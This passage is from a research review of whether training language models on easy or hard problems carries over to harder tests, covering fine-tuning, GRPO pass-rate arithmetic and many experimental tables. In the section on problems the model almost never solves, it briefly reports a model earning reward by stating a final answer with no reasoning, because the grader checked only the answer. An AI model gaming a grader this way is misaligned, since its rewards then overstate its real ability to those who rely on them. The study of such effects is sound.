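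In a second experiment, they deliberately mislabelled some of the MMLU training data, giving hard examples twice the error rate of easy ones. Training on easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic. The researchers cite estimates that experts get about 10% of MMLU questions wrong and at least 28% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Error estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are similar.

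Both experiments used linear probes rather than prompting or fine-tuning, and the noise experiment covered only one dataset. Real labelling mistakes may also do more damage than artificial ones. If experts share a misconception, their wrong labels will be consistent, and a model could learn the misconception as if it were a rule.

### Why might ten easy examples be enough?

Ten third-grade science questions could not teach anyone college physics. Hase and colleagues propose that the examples instead elicit knowledge the model already has from pretraining. In the podcast interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (AXRP, 2024), Hase describes the examples as a cue that the task is biology and that the model should answer as a biology student would. On this account, the difficulty of the examples matters little because an easy biology question identifies the subject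 about as well as a hard one.

The researchers also suggest that a model may represent internally whether a piece of text is true, and that this representation may be the same for simple and advanced statements. Training on easy questions would then teach the model to base its answers on that representation, and it would do the same on hard questions.

A less interesting possibility is that the examples show only the format, such as that the answer must be one of four options. To test this, the researchers built prompts in the same format from questions a small child could answer, such as which of four things is usually yellow (cheese). ChatGPT generated 50 of these questions for MMLU and 40 for StrategyQA. If only format mattered, these prompts should have worked as well as real exam questions.

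They did not. The researchers tested Llama-2-70b and Mixtral on both datasets, and in three of the four cases the best prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. But the trivial questions still helped. In the AXRP interview, Hase estimated that they account for "somewhere around half" of the effect of easy training, though he said the figure was noisy. Since the trivial questions come with true answers, that half includes any benefit from prompting the model to be truthful, as well as the benefit of showing the format. The other half presumably comes from cues about the subject and the kind of exam.

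The researchers ran this control only on MMLU and StrategyQA, where the model chooses between given answers. It would have been most useful on GSM8K, where the jump from 4.8% to 56.2% suggests that the form of the examples mattered a great deal. In the StrategyQA control, hard examples oddly gave no improvement when Llama-2-70b had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers take this as further evidence that format is not enough, since the hard examples had the right format too. The lack of improvement also means that an SGR for this setting would have a denominator of about zero.

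Elicitation would explain why these results are so much better than those in earlier research on compositional generalization, which tests whether a network can combine familiar steps in new ways. Networks in those studies often failed when the test problems needed more steps than the training problems. They typically had little pretraining, whereas Llama-2 had a great deal. This explanation also limits what one can conclude from the experiment. In the interview, Hase calls the results promising for a model that is already competent at a task and only needs steering towards it. He distinguishes this from a truly novel task, for which the model may have no relevant knowledge to bring out.

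More recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that easy training taps a general representation of truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to claims from a political fact-checking website, with a prompt that asked whether each claim was factually correct. The probe's answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. The researchers think political leaning stands out more than truth in the model's internal representations, so the probe picks it up first.

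The same kind of probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because going from number comparisons to politics or hacking is a much bigger jump than going from high-school to college science. But Canavan and colleagues argue that standard test sets make easy-to-hard methods look better than they are, because those sets have no other prominent feature that the model could pick up on instead of the truth.

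### Evidence from newer models

Language models have improved a lot since Llama-2. Several later studies have compared easy and hard training data on newer models, though none repeats the original experiment exactly.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the elicitation account. Du and colleagues wanted to know how few examples it takes to get a pretrained model to reason at length, trying out approaches and checking its own work. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that already reasons this way, write 512 solutions to each of 50 competition maths problems. They classed problems it solved more than 70% of the time as easy and those it solved less than 30% of the time as hard. From each difficulty level they took ten problems with five correct solutions apiece, all of similar length. They then fine-tuned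 Qwen2.5-32B on each set of 50 solutions and tested it on 256 problems from recent high-school competitions.

| Training problems | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21.2% | 31.6% |
| Medium | 21.0% | 34.4% |
| Hard | 19.4% | 35.9% |

All three versions did far better than a larger maths model without this kind of training, which scored 11.7% and 16.1%. Differences between the three were small and inconsistent. The version trained on easy problems did better on single attempts, while the one trained on hard problems did better on majority answers. With 256 test problems, each majority score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the 4-point advantage for hard problems could be chance. The range of difficulty was also narrow, since even the easy problems came from competition maths.

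Other results from Du and colleagues suggest that the solutions brought out an ability the model already had. Training on fifty solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on fifty correct ones. Training on solutions that experienced human competitors wrote for the same problems gave single-attempt accuracy of only 3.9% to 5.5%, even when the competitors set out their thinking in detail. The same training failed to produce this kind of reasoning in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, which may have had less ability to bring out.

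Hard problems usually have long solutions, so a study that doesn't control for length may attribute to difficulty an effect that is partly due to length. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared training on single hard problems with training on pairs of unrelated easier problems, joined so that the reasoning was about equally long. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, after training on either kind. In another comparison, using easy problems with several parts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.3% after the easier data and 10% after the harder data, a difference of one problem. When they kept difficulty fixed and increased the length of the reasoning from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text), accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%.

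*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also found that training on easy problems can help on harder ones. It studied tasks such as planning, measured each problem's complexity by the size of the graph that describes it, and trained only on problems up to a fixed size. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on larger problems, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO did best. Whether easy data transfers may therefore depend on the training method as well as the model.

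In other studies, hard data worked better. According to *ScaleDiff* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 192,000 difficult problems gave a score of 56.6 across three maths benchmarks, compared with 53.3 for the same number of simple ones. *LPDS* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on variations of school word problems that the model had first answered incorrectly. Training on any difficulty level improved accuracy overall, but harder variations gave more consistent gains.

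Hard examples had their largest advantage in translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) measured how often translations used the correct technical terms. Accuracy rose from 78.7% with only easy training examples to 89.9% with the same number of hard ones. A training set in which a quarter of the examples were hard produced 71% of that gain. These three studies show that easy data can be clearly worse overall, but they do not directly contradict the finding about hard tests because they tested on broad sets of problems.

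A mixture of difficulties may work better than either extreme. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports on a method in which a model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. With this method, training on only very easy or only very hard maths problems generally gave worse results than training on a varied set. Kordi and colleagues, who used ten levels of difficulty, also recommend training on a range.

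The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on maths problems, varying both the difficulty and the number of examples. They measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For each training set size, accuracy was highest at an intermediate difficulty, and this best difficulty rose as the training set grew. In a separate test, removing the hardest tenth of the data helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

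They attribute this to a trade-off between two kinds of error. A model trained on easy problems learns them well from few examples but must then extrapolate to harder ones, while a model trained on hard problems extrapolates less but needs many more examples to learn anything general. Hase and colleagues used at most 320 examples, a small enough number that easy data should look best, while *ScaleDiff* used 192,000. However, longer solutions also give a model more text to learn from, so this study doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

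Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which easy training made hard performance worse. They generated artificial word problems with a known number of arithmetic operations and gave the model some practice on problems with two to eight operations. Further training on relatively easy problems improved its accuracy on easy tests but lowered it on harder ones. The SGR would be negative here if training on hard data helped. On the elicitation account, this may have happened because the model had practiced only short problems of this kind, so it may have had little hidden ability on long ones for the easy examples to bring out.

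## Why do hard examples win in some reinforcement learning experiments and fail in others?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong. Training on hard problems works well when "hard" means that the model occasionally solves them, and badly when it means that the model almost never does. Easy problems stop being useful once the model always solves them, because every attempt then earns the same reward. This explains much of the conflict between the published results. Part of the largest reported advantage for hard problems may also come from better-formatted answers rather than better mathematics.

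### How a model learns from one problem

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, it has four steps:

1. The model writes G solutions, where G is often 8.
2. Each correct solution earns a reward r of 1, and each wrong one earns 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result, A = r − mean(r), is the solution's advantage.
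4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every solution's reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

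A problem is therefore useful only when it produces a mixed group, with at least one correct and one wrong solution. If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G solutions are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. This leaves

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, also differ in how much they change the model. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), where p is the pass rate and G is the number of answers in the group. For a given group size, the update is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

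| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group (G = 8) | Expected squared size of the update, relative to a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 19% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% |
| 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both formulas give the same result for a 5% pass rate as for a 95% one. The argument for hard problems is that, as the model improves, a problem it solves 5% of the time moves towards 50%, where it is most useful, while one it solves 95% of the time moves towards 100%, where it is useless. Larger groups help when successes are rare, but not when the pass rate is zero. With 64 solutions, a problem with a 1% pass rate produces a mixed group 47% of the time, though this takes eight times as much compute.

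### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues compared training on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, the tenth nearest the median difficulty, and a random tenth. They used GSM8K and Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task in which the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. They estimated pass rates from only five sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and ten per Shuffled Objects problem, so the rates are noisy. Each model trained for 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight solutions per step. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test set.

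| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

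Training on the hardest tenth gave the largest gain in all six cases, but the Shuffled Objects results are based on very little data. That task had only 125 training problems, so a tenth was 12 problems, and the model saw each one more than 80 times.

The researchers measured the share of training steps with a mixed group, which they call the learnable percentage. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 34.1% with the hardest problems and 3.7% with the easiest. Over 1,000 steps, that is about 341 mixed groups compared with 37. The gain per mixed group was about 0.1 percentage points with either kind of problem. The easiest problems may therefore have failed because they rarely produced mixed groups, rather than because the model learned less from each group. This comparison is rough, since the first few updates often bring the largest gains.

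The learnable percentage accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains across all the models and selection methods (R² = 0.66). But on GSM8K, random problems beat ones of middle difficulty for all three models, despite producing slightly fewer mixed groups. A random sample covers a wider range of difficulty, which may have helped.

The advantage of hard problems nearly disappeared with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, for which even the easiest problems produced mixed groups in 20.9% of steps. It gained 40.3 points on GSM8K from training on the hardest tenth of problems, 39.4 from the middle tenth or a random tenth, and 36.5 from the easiest. Easy training therefore achieved 91% of the gain from hard training, compared with 21% for Qwen3-14B. This measure resembles the supervision gap recovered, but it covers the whole test set instead of only the hard questions.

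In a further experiment, Pikus and colleagues took 1,000 GSM8K problems and separated those that a model solved less than 25% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, 409 problems were this hard. Training only on these gave a test accuracy of 84%, compared with 68% for an equal number of the other problems and 77% for all 1,000, which included the same 409. If every run lasted 1,000 steps, as in the main experiment, the first model trained on each hard problem about 2.4 times, while the model given all 1,000 trained on each one once. The easier problems may have lowered accuracy only by using up training steps.

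### How much of the gain is better mathematics?

These experiments do not show that hard training data is best for hard tests, because the scores cover each whole test set. The one harder test was 15 questions from the AIME 2025 competition, and a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The reported rise from 33.3% to 40.0% is a difference of one question, since Qwen3-4B solved five questions before training and six after training on the hardest tenth of the examples. It solved five after training on the easiest tenth or a random tenth, and four after training on the middle tenth.

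The starting scores on GSM8K are a bigger concern. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of 34.2 points means Qwen3-4B started at 65.8% or lower. If it finished near the 84% of the other experiment, it started at about 50%. But *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) reports 84.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the same family with less than half the parameters. Even with only pretraining, that smaller model scored 67.8%.

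Qwen3-4B could therefore probably solve many of the problems it appeared to fail. Perhaps it gave its answers in a form that the checking program did not recognise, or reached the length limit before finishing. The researchers also used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, but compression alone is unlikely to reduce accuracy so much.

Formatting and length problems could also explain why training on the hardest tenth of problems worked so well. The "hardest" problems would include those on which the model usually formatted its answer badly or wrote too much. GRPO would reward the few attempts that avoided these faults, and the improvement could carry over to other problems. Training on the easiest problems would not produce this improvement, because the model already answered them in an acceptable form.

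The results for Llama-3.1-8B support the same interpretation. It gained 36.5 points from training on the problems it already solved most reliably, which can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. Hiss and colleagues mention a similar case, in which reinforcement learning on a single problem raised maths scores but most of the gain came from correcting the answer format. Rescoring the original Qwen3-4B with a more lenient program and a longer limit would help test this explanation. Until someone does that, the 34-point gain is weak evidence that hard problems improve reasoning.

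Training on hard problems also worked better in a study of questions about charts. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes images as well as text. Their easy set had 6,200 questions that ask for a single value, such as the sodium content of one sample. The hard set had 448 questions that take several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-longest running time.

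| Training data | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| 6,200 easy questions | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| 448 hard questions | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| 10 hard questions | 39.1% | 39.1% |

During training, accuracy on the easy questions soon levelled off at around 90%, while accuracy on the hard ones started at about 20% and kept rising. If every hard question had a 20% pass rate, 83% of groups of eight answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones, so these questions were at a useful difficulty for GRPO.

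The comparison is flawed because the two sets come from different collections of charts. Hard training may have worked better because of the charts themselves, or because MultiChartQA also has questions that take several steps. Training on ten hard questions produced two thirds of the full gain on MultiChartQA, which suggests that it mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

### When the model almost never succeeds

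*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. In that paper, a problem counts as hard if the model fails all eight attempts at it. Two Qwen2.5-Math models gained most from medium problems, less from easy ones and least from hard ones. Adding the hard problems to the easy and medium ones made the result worse.

The results probably differ because these hard problems remained too difficult for the model to solve. In the same study, none of the runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem solved any of the hard test problems. In the GSM8K experiment, Qwen3-4B produced groups with both correct and incorrect answers on a third of its training steps with the hardest problems, so it must have solved many of them at least occasionally.

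Hard problems can also reduce accuracy when the model gets the right answer for a bad reason. Training on a single easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. The effects of training on a single hard problem varied widely, and some hard problems pushed the model below its original accuracy. On one geometry problem, the model wrote the answer, 40, without any reasoning, and was rewarded because the grading program checked only the final answer.

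The version of GRPO in that study gives such accidents more influence because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each correct solution when seven are correct. A lucky guess on a hard problem therefore gets about seven times as much weight as a correct solution to an easy one.

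Leaving out hard problems can improve small models' results on hard tests. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on MATH and compared training on levels 1 to 3 with training on all five levels.

| Model size | Test problems | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | All levels | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | All levels | 38.4% | 36.6% |
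| 1.5 billion | Level 4 | 29.0% | 24.9% |
| 1.5 billion | Level 5 | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 billion | All levels | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| 3 billion | Level 4 | 38.1% | 36.7% |

A random sample from all five levels, the same size as the easy set, gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a lower score than the full dataset did, so the easy set's smaller size was not what helped. But harder problems earned larger rewards, so including levels 4 and 5 also changed the scale of the rewards.

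Even training on the school problems in GSM8K transferred well to MATH. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.1% after training on GSM8K and 51.2% after training on all levels of MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also did better with GSM8K, scoring 44.6% compared with 39.0%, but the smallest model did worse, scoring 16.3% compared with 20.2%. Yadav and colleagues expect hard problems to become better for training than easy ones in models with 70 billion parameters or more, which can solve more of the hard problems.

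### Can easier problems make hard ones solvable?

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with no success on hard problems can learn to solve them by training on easier ones as well. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts, together with easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The table shows the model's single-attempt accuracy on the hard training problems and on two competitions, AIME and the more difficult HMMT (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament).

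| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard + 256 easier | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard + about 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

The original model solved 0.6% of the hard problems rather than 0%, so the selection was noisy and included some problems with a true pass rate above zero. Training on the hard problems alone raised accuracy on them to 13.6%, and adding easier problems cut this sharply. The share of hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell less, from 32.9% to about 24% or 25%.

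However, adding easier problems greatly improved the competition results. The hard column measures progress on the training problems, while the competition columns measure performance on new ones. A developer would therefore choose the mixture to get a better general maths model, but leave out the easier problems if the goal were to solve those particular hard ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute the slower progress on hard problems to interference. The model uses the same weights for all problems, and updates come mostly from the problems that already earn rewards. Changes that help with those problems can make the model less likely to solve the others. A simpler possibility is that the model practised the hard problems less often, because they made up only a fifth of the larger mixture. But their solve rate also levelled off during training, which less practice does not obviously explain.

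To isolate the effect, the researchers trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the model earned no reward until it succeeded once by chance, then improved quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. A closely related problem of no lower difficulty than the unrelated one did less harm. Whether it helped at all is unclear, because training was slightly faster with it according to the text, but took many more steps than with the hard problem alone according to the caption. This illustration uses too few problems to show how common interference is.

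*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in two models with 3 billion parameters. Easy problems produced larger gradients, so they had more influence on the updates to the models' weights. Training only on hard problems was much slower, but when given 128 attempts, the resulting models solved more of the problems that the original models couldn't solve than models trained on the full dataset did.

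### Making hard problems easier

If the model never solves a problem, one option is to give it help during training. Qu and colleagues propose showing the model the opening of a human-written solution and having it continue from there. They use the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once. The model also practises the same problems without this hint, and the tests contain no hints.

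Hints raised accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 15.5%, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%. They also greatly reduced the harm from adding easier problems. With about 1,000 easier problems in the mix, accuracy on the hard problems was 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without. The model with hints did slightly better on HMMT, at 40.5% versus 37.0%.

The benefit probably carries over to problems without hints because the model revisits the early steps as it reasons. When the researchers told it not to restate or revisit the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. The method's drawback is that someone must write a solution to each hard problem, not just supply the final answer. Simply fine-tuning the model on the full human solutions yielded only 2.0% on the hard problems.

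Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, made hard problems easier without using written solutions. They took problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts and had a model rewrite each one in three simpler forms: multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten options, and a question with the answer partly filled in. If the answer was 101, for example, the partly filled-in form might show only the first digit. Each problem started in the four-option form and moved to the next form once the model being trained got it right at least half the time, ending with the original question.

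Offering four options raised the model's accuracy from zero to 33.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. This solves the problem of missing rewards, but many of the rewards must go to lucky guesses. Guessing alone would produce both right and wrong answers in about 90% of groups of eight.

Even so, the method improved accuracy on the original questions from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Some of this gain may come from memorization, since the models had seen the correct answers among the options. On five other tests, average accuracy rose by about 4 points for both models. For Qwen, nearly two thirds of that rise came from GPQA, which is also multiple choice, so practice with the format may have contributed.

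Ordinary GRPO on the same problems did much worse. Qwen reached 6.4% on the hard problems, Llama stayed at zero, and both lost about 4 points on average across the other five tests. Qwen's small success is unsurprising, because some of the "unsolvable" problems were only very hard. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing it 64 times in a row.

Many of the other problems were faulty, as with the hard-to-learn examples of Swayamdipta and colleagues. The selection produced 8,922 problems, but GPT-5.4 classified only 5,922 as complete and answerable. Some referred to missing figures. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 solve each problem three times, its majority answer matched the official one on only 958. GPT-5.4 may have been wrong on some of the rest, but Llama still scored higher on a general maths test after training on the 958 problems (32.2%) than after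 training on all 8,922 (24.2%).

### Is moderate difficulty better?

Sun and colleagues built a selection method around their formula, which favours problems with a pass rate near 50%. Testing the model on every problem at every step would be slow, so they test it on 256 problems and predict its pass rate on the rest from their similarity to those 256. In six combinations of models and maths datasets, the method reached the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO in 23% to 62% less time. These figures overstate the benefit of choosing moderately difficult problems, because part of the saving came from reusing recent solutions, which makes each step faster.

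Learning faster does not guarantee a better final model. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways, running each three times. During training, they measured each problem's pass rate from eight solutions and updated the model only on problems within a chosen range. One version used medium problems throughout, while the other moved through five increasingly difficult ranges.

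| Training method | Pass rate of the problems in use | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | All | 64.4% |
| Medium problems throughout | 37.5–62.5% | 64.5% |
| Increasing difficulty, fourth range | 25–50% | 65.9% |
| Increasing difficulty, fifth range | 12.5–37.5% | 64.1% |

The fourth range did best in all three runs, and accuracy fell each time the model moved to the fifth. But the fourth range's lead over medium problems was only 1.4 points, or about 19 questions in a test of 1,319. The model had also trained on easier problems before reaching the fourth range, so the benefit may come from the sequence. Sorting all the problems from easy to hard before training gave about half of that 1.4-point lead, with an accuracy of 65.2%.

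The experiment also shows that difficulty labels go out of date quickly. Of 270 problems that started in the medium range, only 56 were still in it at the end of an ordinary GRPO run. A set of "medium" problems chosen before training may soon consist mostly of easier or harder ones, though part of this turnover is noise in the pass rates.

Medium problems also worked well in programming. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B Base on equal numbers of easy, medium or hard problems. Easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but medium ones matched or beat them overall and did better on the medium and hard parts of the test. Progress was much slower with hard problems because rewards were rare.

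Some of the disagreement over hard and moderate problems is only about names. Researchers attach the same labels to very different pass rates:

| Study | Label | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Moderately hard | 25–50% |
| Qu and colleagues | Easy | About 30% |
| Pikus and colleagues | "Base wrong" | Below 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hard | 0 of 64 attempts |
| Qu and colleagues | Hard | 0 of 128 attempts |

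The "easy" problems that raised AIME scores in the interference experiment would count as moderately hard in the GSM8K study. So in both cases, training worked better on problems that the model usually fails but still solves fairly regularly. Problems with pass rates below 25% can also work well, as they did for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, if the model soon starts to solve them.

### Learning from problems the model always solves

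GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every solution is correct, even though some correct solutions may be better than others. To use these differences, Hiss and colleagues took problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved in all eight attempts, ranked the solutions by quality, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. They used preference training on a fixed set of solutions, not reinforcement learning.

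The experiments used two main ways of ranking solutions. In one, the model compared its own solutions in pairs and chose the better of each pair. In the other, solutions were ranked by how confident the model was in each successive piece of text, from most to least confident.

The confidence ranking worked well on long sums. Before training, the model's accuracy on sums of 6 to 10 numbers, each with 6 to 10 digits, was 10.6%. Training with the ranking on shorter sums that the model already solved every time raised accuracy to 22.4%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to those shorter sums raised it to only 14.6%, so the ranking helped beyond the extra practice. This is a clear case of easy-to-hard generalization, though on a narrow task that repeats the same operation.

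Results on GSM8K were weaker and depended on how the solutions were ranked. Training on the confidence ranking raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.2%, and training on rankings by the larger Qwen3-30B raised it to 75.5%. Training on the model's own judgements gave 69.3% with one method and only 55.4% with another. Those judgements had a slight tendency to disagree with the larger model's, so the training may have favoured worse solutions.

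The gains also nearly disappeared in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Its score rose only from 84.3% to 84.4% with the larger model's rankings and fell to 82.1% with the confidence ranking. The base model's earlier improvement on GSM8K may therefore have come largely from learning to write the kind of solution that ordinary instruction tuning already teaches.

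## How far does training at one difficulty level carry to easier and harder levels?

Supervised fine-tuning at one level of difficulty helps mainly at nearby levels. At distant levels, it sometimes leaves a model worse than before training. Two separate studies found that transfer is best at similar difficulty, but most of their training and test sets were small. Some of the losses may come from the style of the training answers or differences in subject matter. The evidence that training on hard problems also helps on easy ones is stronger for reinforcement learning.

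### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) compared ten levels of difficulty, whereas most of the experiments described so far compare two or three. They used ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH, BBH (a mixture of tasks that language models find hard) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model for five passes on one of the ten IRT bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest), then tested it on the other nine.

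They did this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and answer questions.

Heatmaps show the results as ten-by-ten grids of coloured squares, with a row for each training bin and a column for each test bin. The value in a square is the model's accuracy on the test bin after training minus its zero-shot accuracy on the same bin. If a model scores 50% on bin 7 zero-shot and 47% after training on bin 2, the square in row 2, column 7 has a value of −3. Gains are blue and losses are red. The diagonal, where the training and test bins are the same, is blank. Squares to the right of it show easy-to-hard generalization, and squares to the left show hard-to-easy generalization.

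The largest gains mostly lie close to the diagonal, where training and test difficulty are similar. Kordi and colleagues report that accuracy declines as the gap between training and test difficulty grows, "eventually dropping below the zero-shot baseline in both directions".

The pattern differs between datasets. With Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the results were as follows:

- **MMLU-Pro:** Training on the easiest bin worked well on neighbouring easy bins, but the results soon got worse from bin 5 upwards.
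- **BBH:** Training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. The squares to the left of the diagonal are negative throughout.
- **ARC:** Almost nothing changed, whichever bin the model trained on.
- **GSM8K:** Training on one bin helped moderately on the others. This was also true of the other Qwen2.5 models, but the Llama models showed no benefit on most bins.

Only MMLU-Pro and BBH clearly fit the pattern of transfer fading as the gap in difficulty between training and test examples grows. On ARC, training produced hardly any improvement that could transfer, and on GSM8K the result depended on the model family.

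### Did earlier studies overestimate transfer?

Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because they mostly used human-based measures of difficulty, divided problems into only two or three groups, and in some cases tested a narrow set of skills.

The first two reasons are related, because a poor measure of difficulty makes the gap between "easy" and "hard" data smaller than it looks. Suppose a researcher trains on the easiest 30% of questions and tests on the hardest 30%. If the researcher's measure matched the IRT ranking exactly, the training questions would fill bins 0 to 2 and the test questions bins 7 to 9, an average gap of 7 bins. If the two rankings correlate at only 0.3, the average gap shrinks to about 2 bins (0.3 × 7 = 2.1). The "easy" and "hard" questions would then be fairly close in difficulty for the model, and Kordi and colleagues also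 found the best transfer between levels of similar difficulty.

This could partly explain why easy data worked well for Hase and colleagues, since most human-based measures of difficulty correlate weakly with difficulty for models. Their results also suggest that the gap in difficulty between training and test questions matters. On college questions, training on third-grade questions recovered a smaller share of the gain than training on high-school questions.

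Finer groups, though, leave less data for training and make the test scores noisier, because each bin contains only a tenth of the questions. Two or three large groups give more precise results but can hide a decline that begins halfway up the scale, such as the one on MMLU-Pro.

### How reliable are the heatmaps?

The table gives the approximate size of each bin and the number of training updates at the stated batch size of eight. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error for one square, assuming fine-tuning switches a fifth of the model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

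| Dataset | Questions per bin | Training updates | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 750 | ±2.5 |
| BBH | 525 | 330 | ±4 |
| GSM8K | 132 | 80 | ±8 |
| MATH | 132 | 80 | ±8 |
| ARC | 117 | 75 | ±8 |
| MuSR | 76 | 50 | ±10 |

On the four smaller datasets, a single square could easily show a gain or loss of 5 points by chance. A trend across many squares is more reliable, but the squares in a column are not independent, because they all use the same zero-shot score. If the untrained model scored unusually high on a bin by chance, that whole column would look worse than it should.

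Kordi and colleagues also report results from only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results vary from run to run. The similar patterns in seven models are somewhat reassuring, though the models share the same questions and bins.

Small training sets are another problem. The researchers tried two datasets with fewer than 55 questions per bin, but left them out of the main results because the models showed no meaningful evidence of learning the tasks. They kept MuSR, which has only about 20 more questions per bin. MMLU-Pro had ten times as many training questions and updates as ARC, so the lack of change on ARC may be partly due to how little training the model received.

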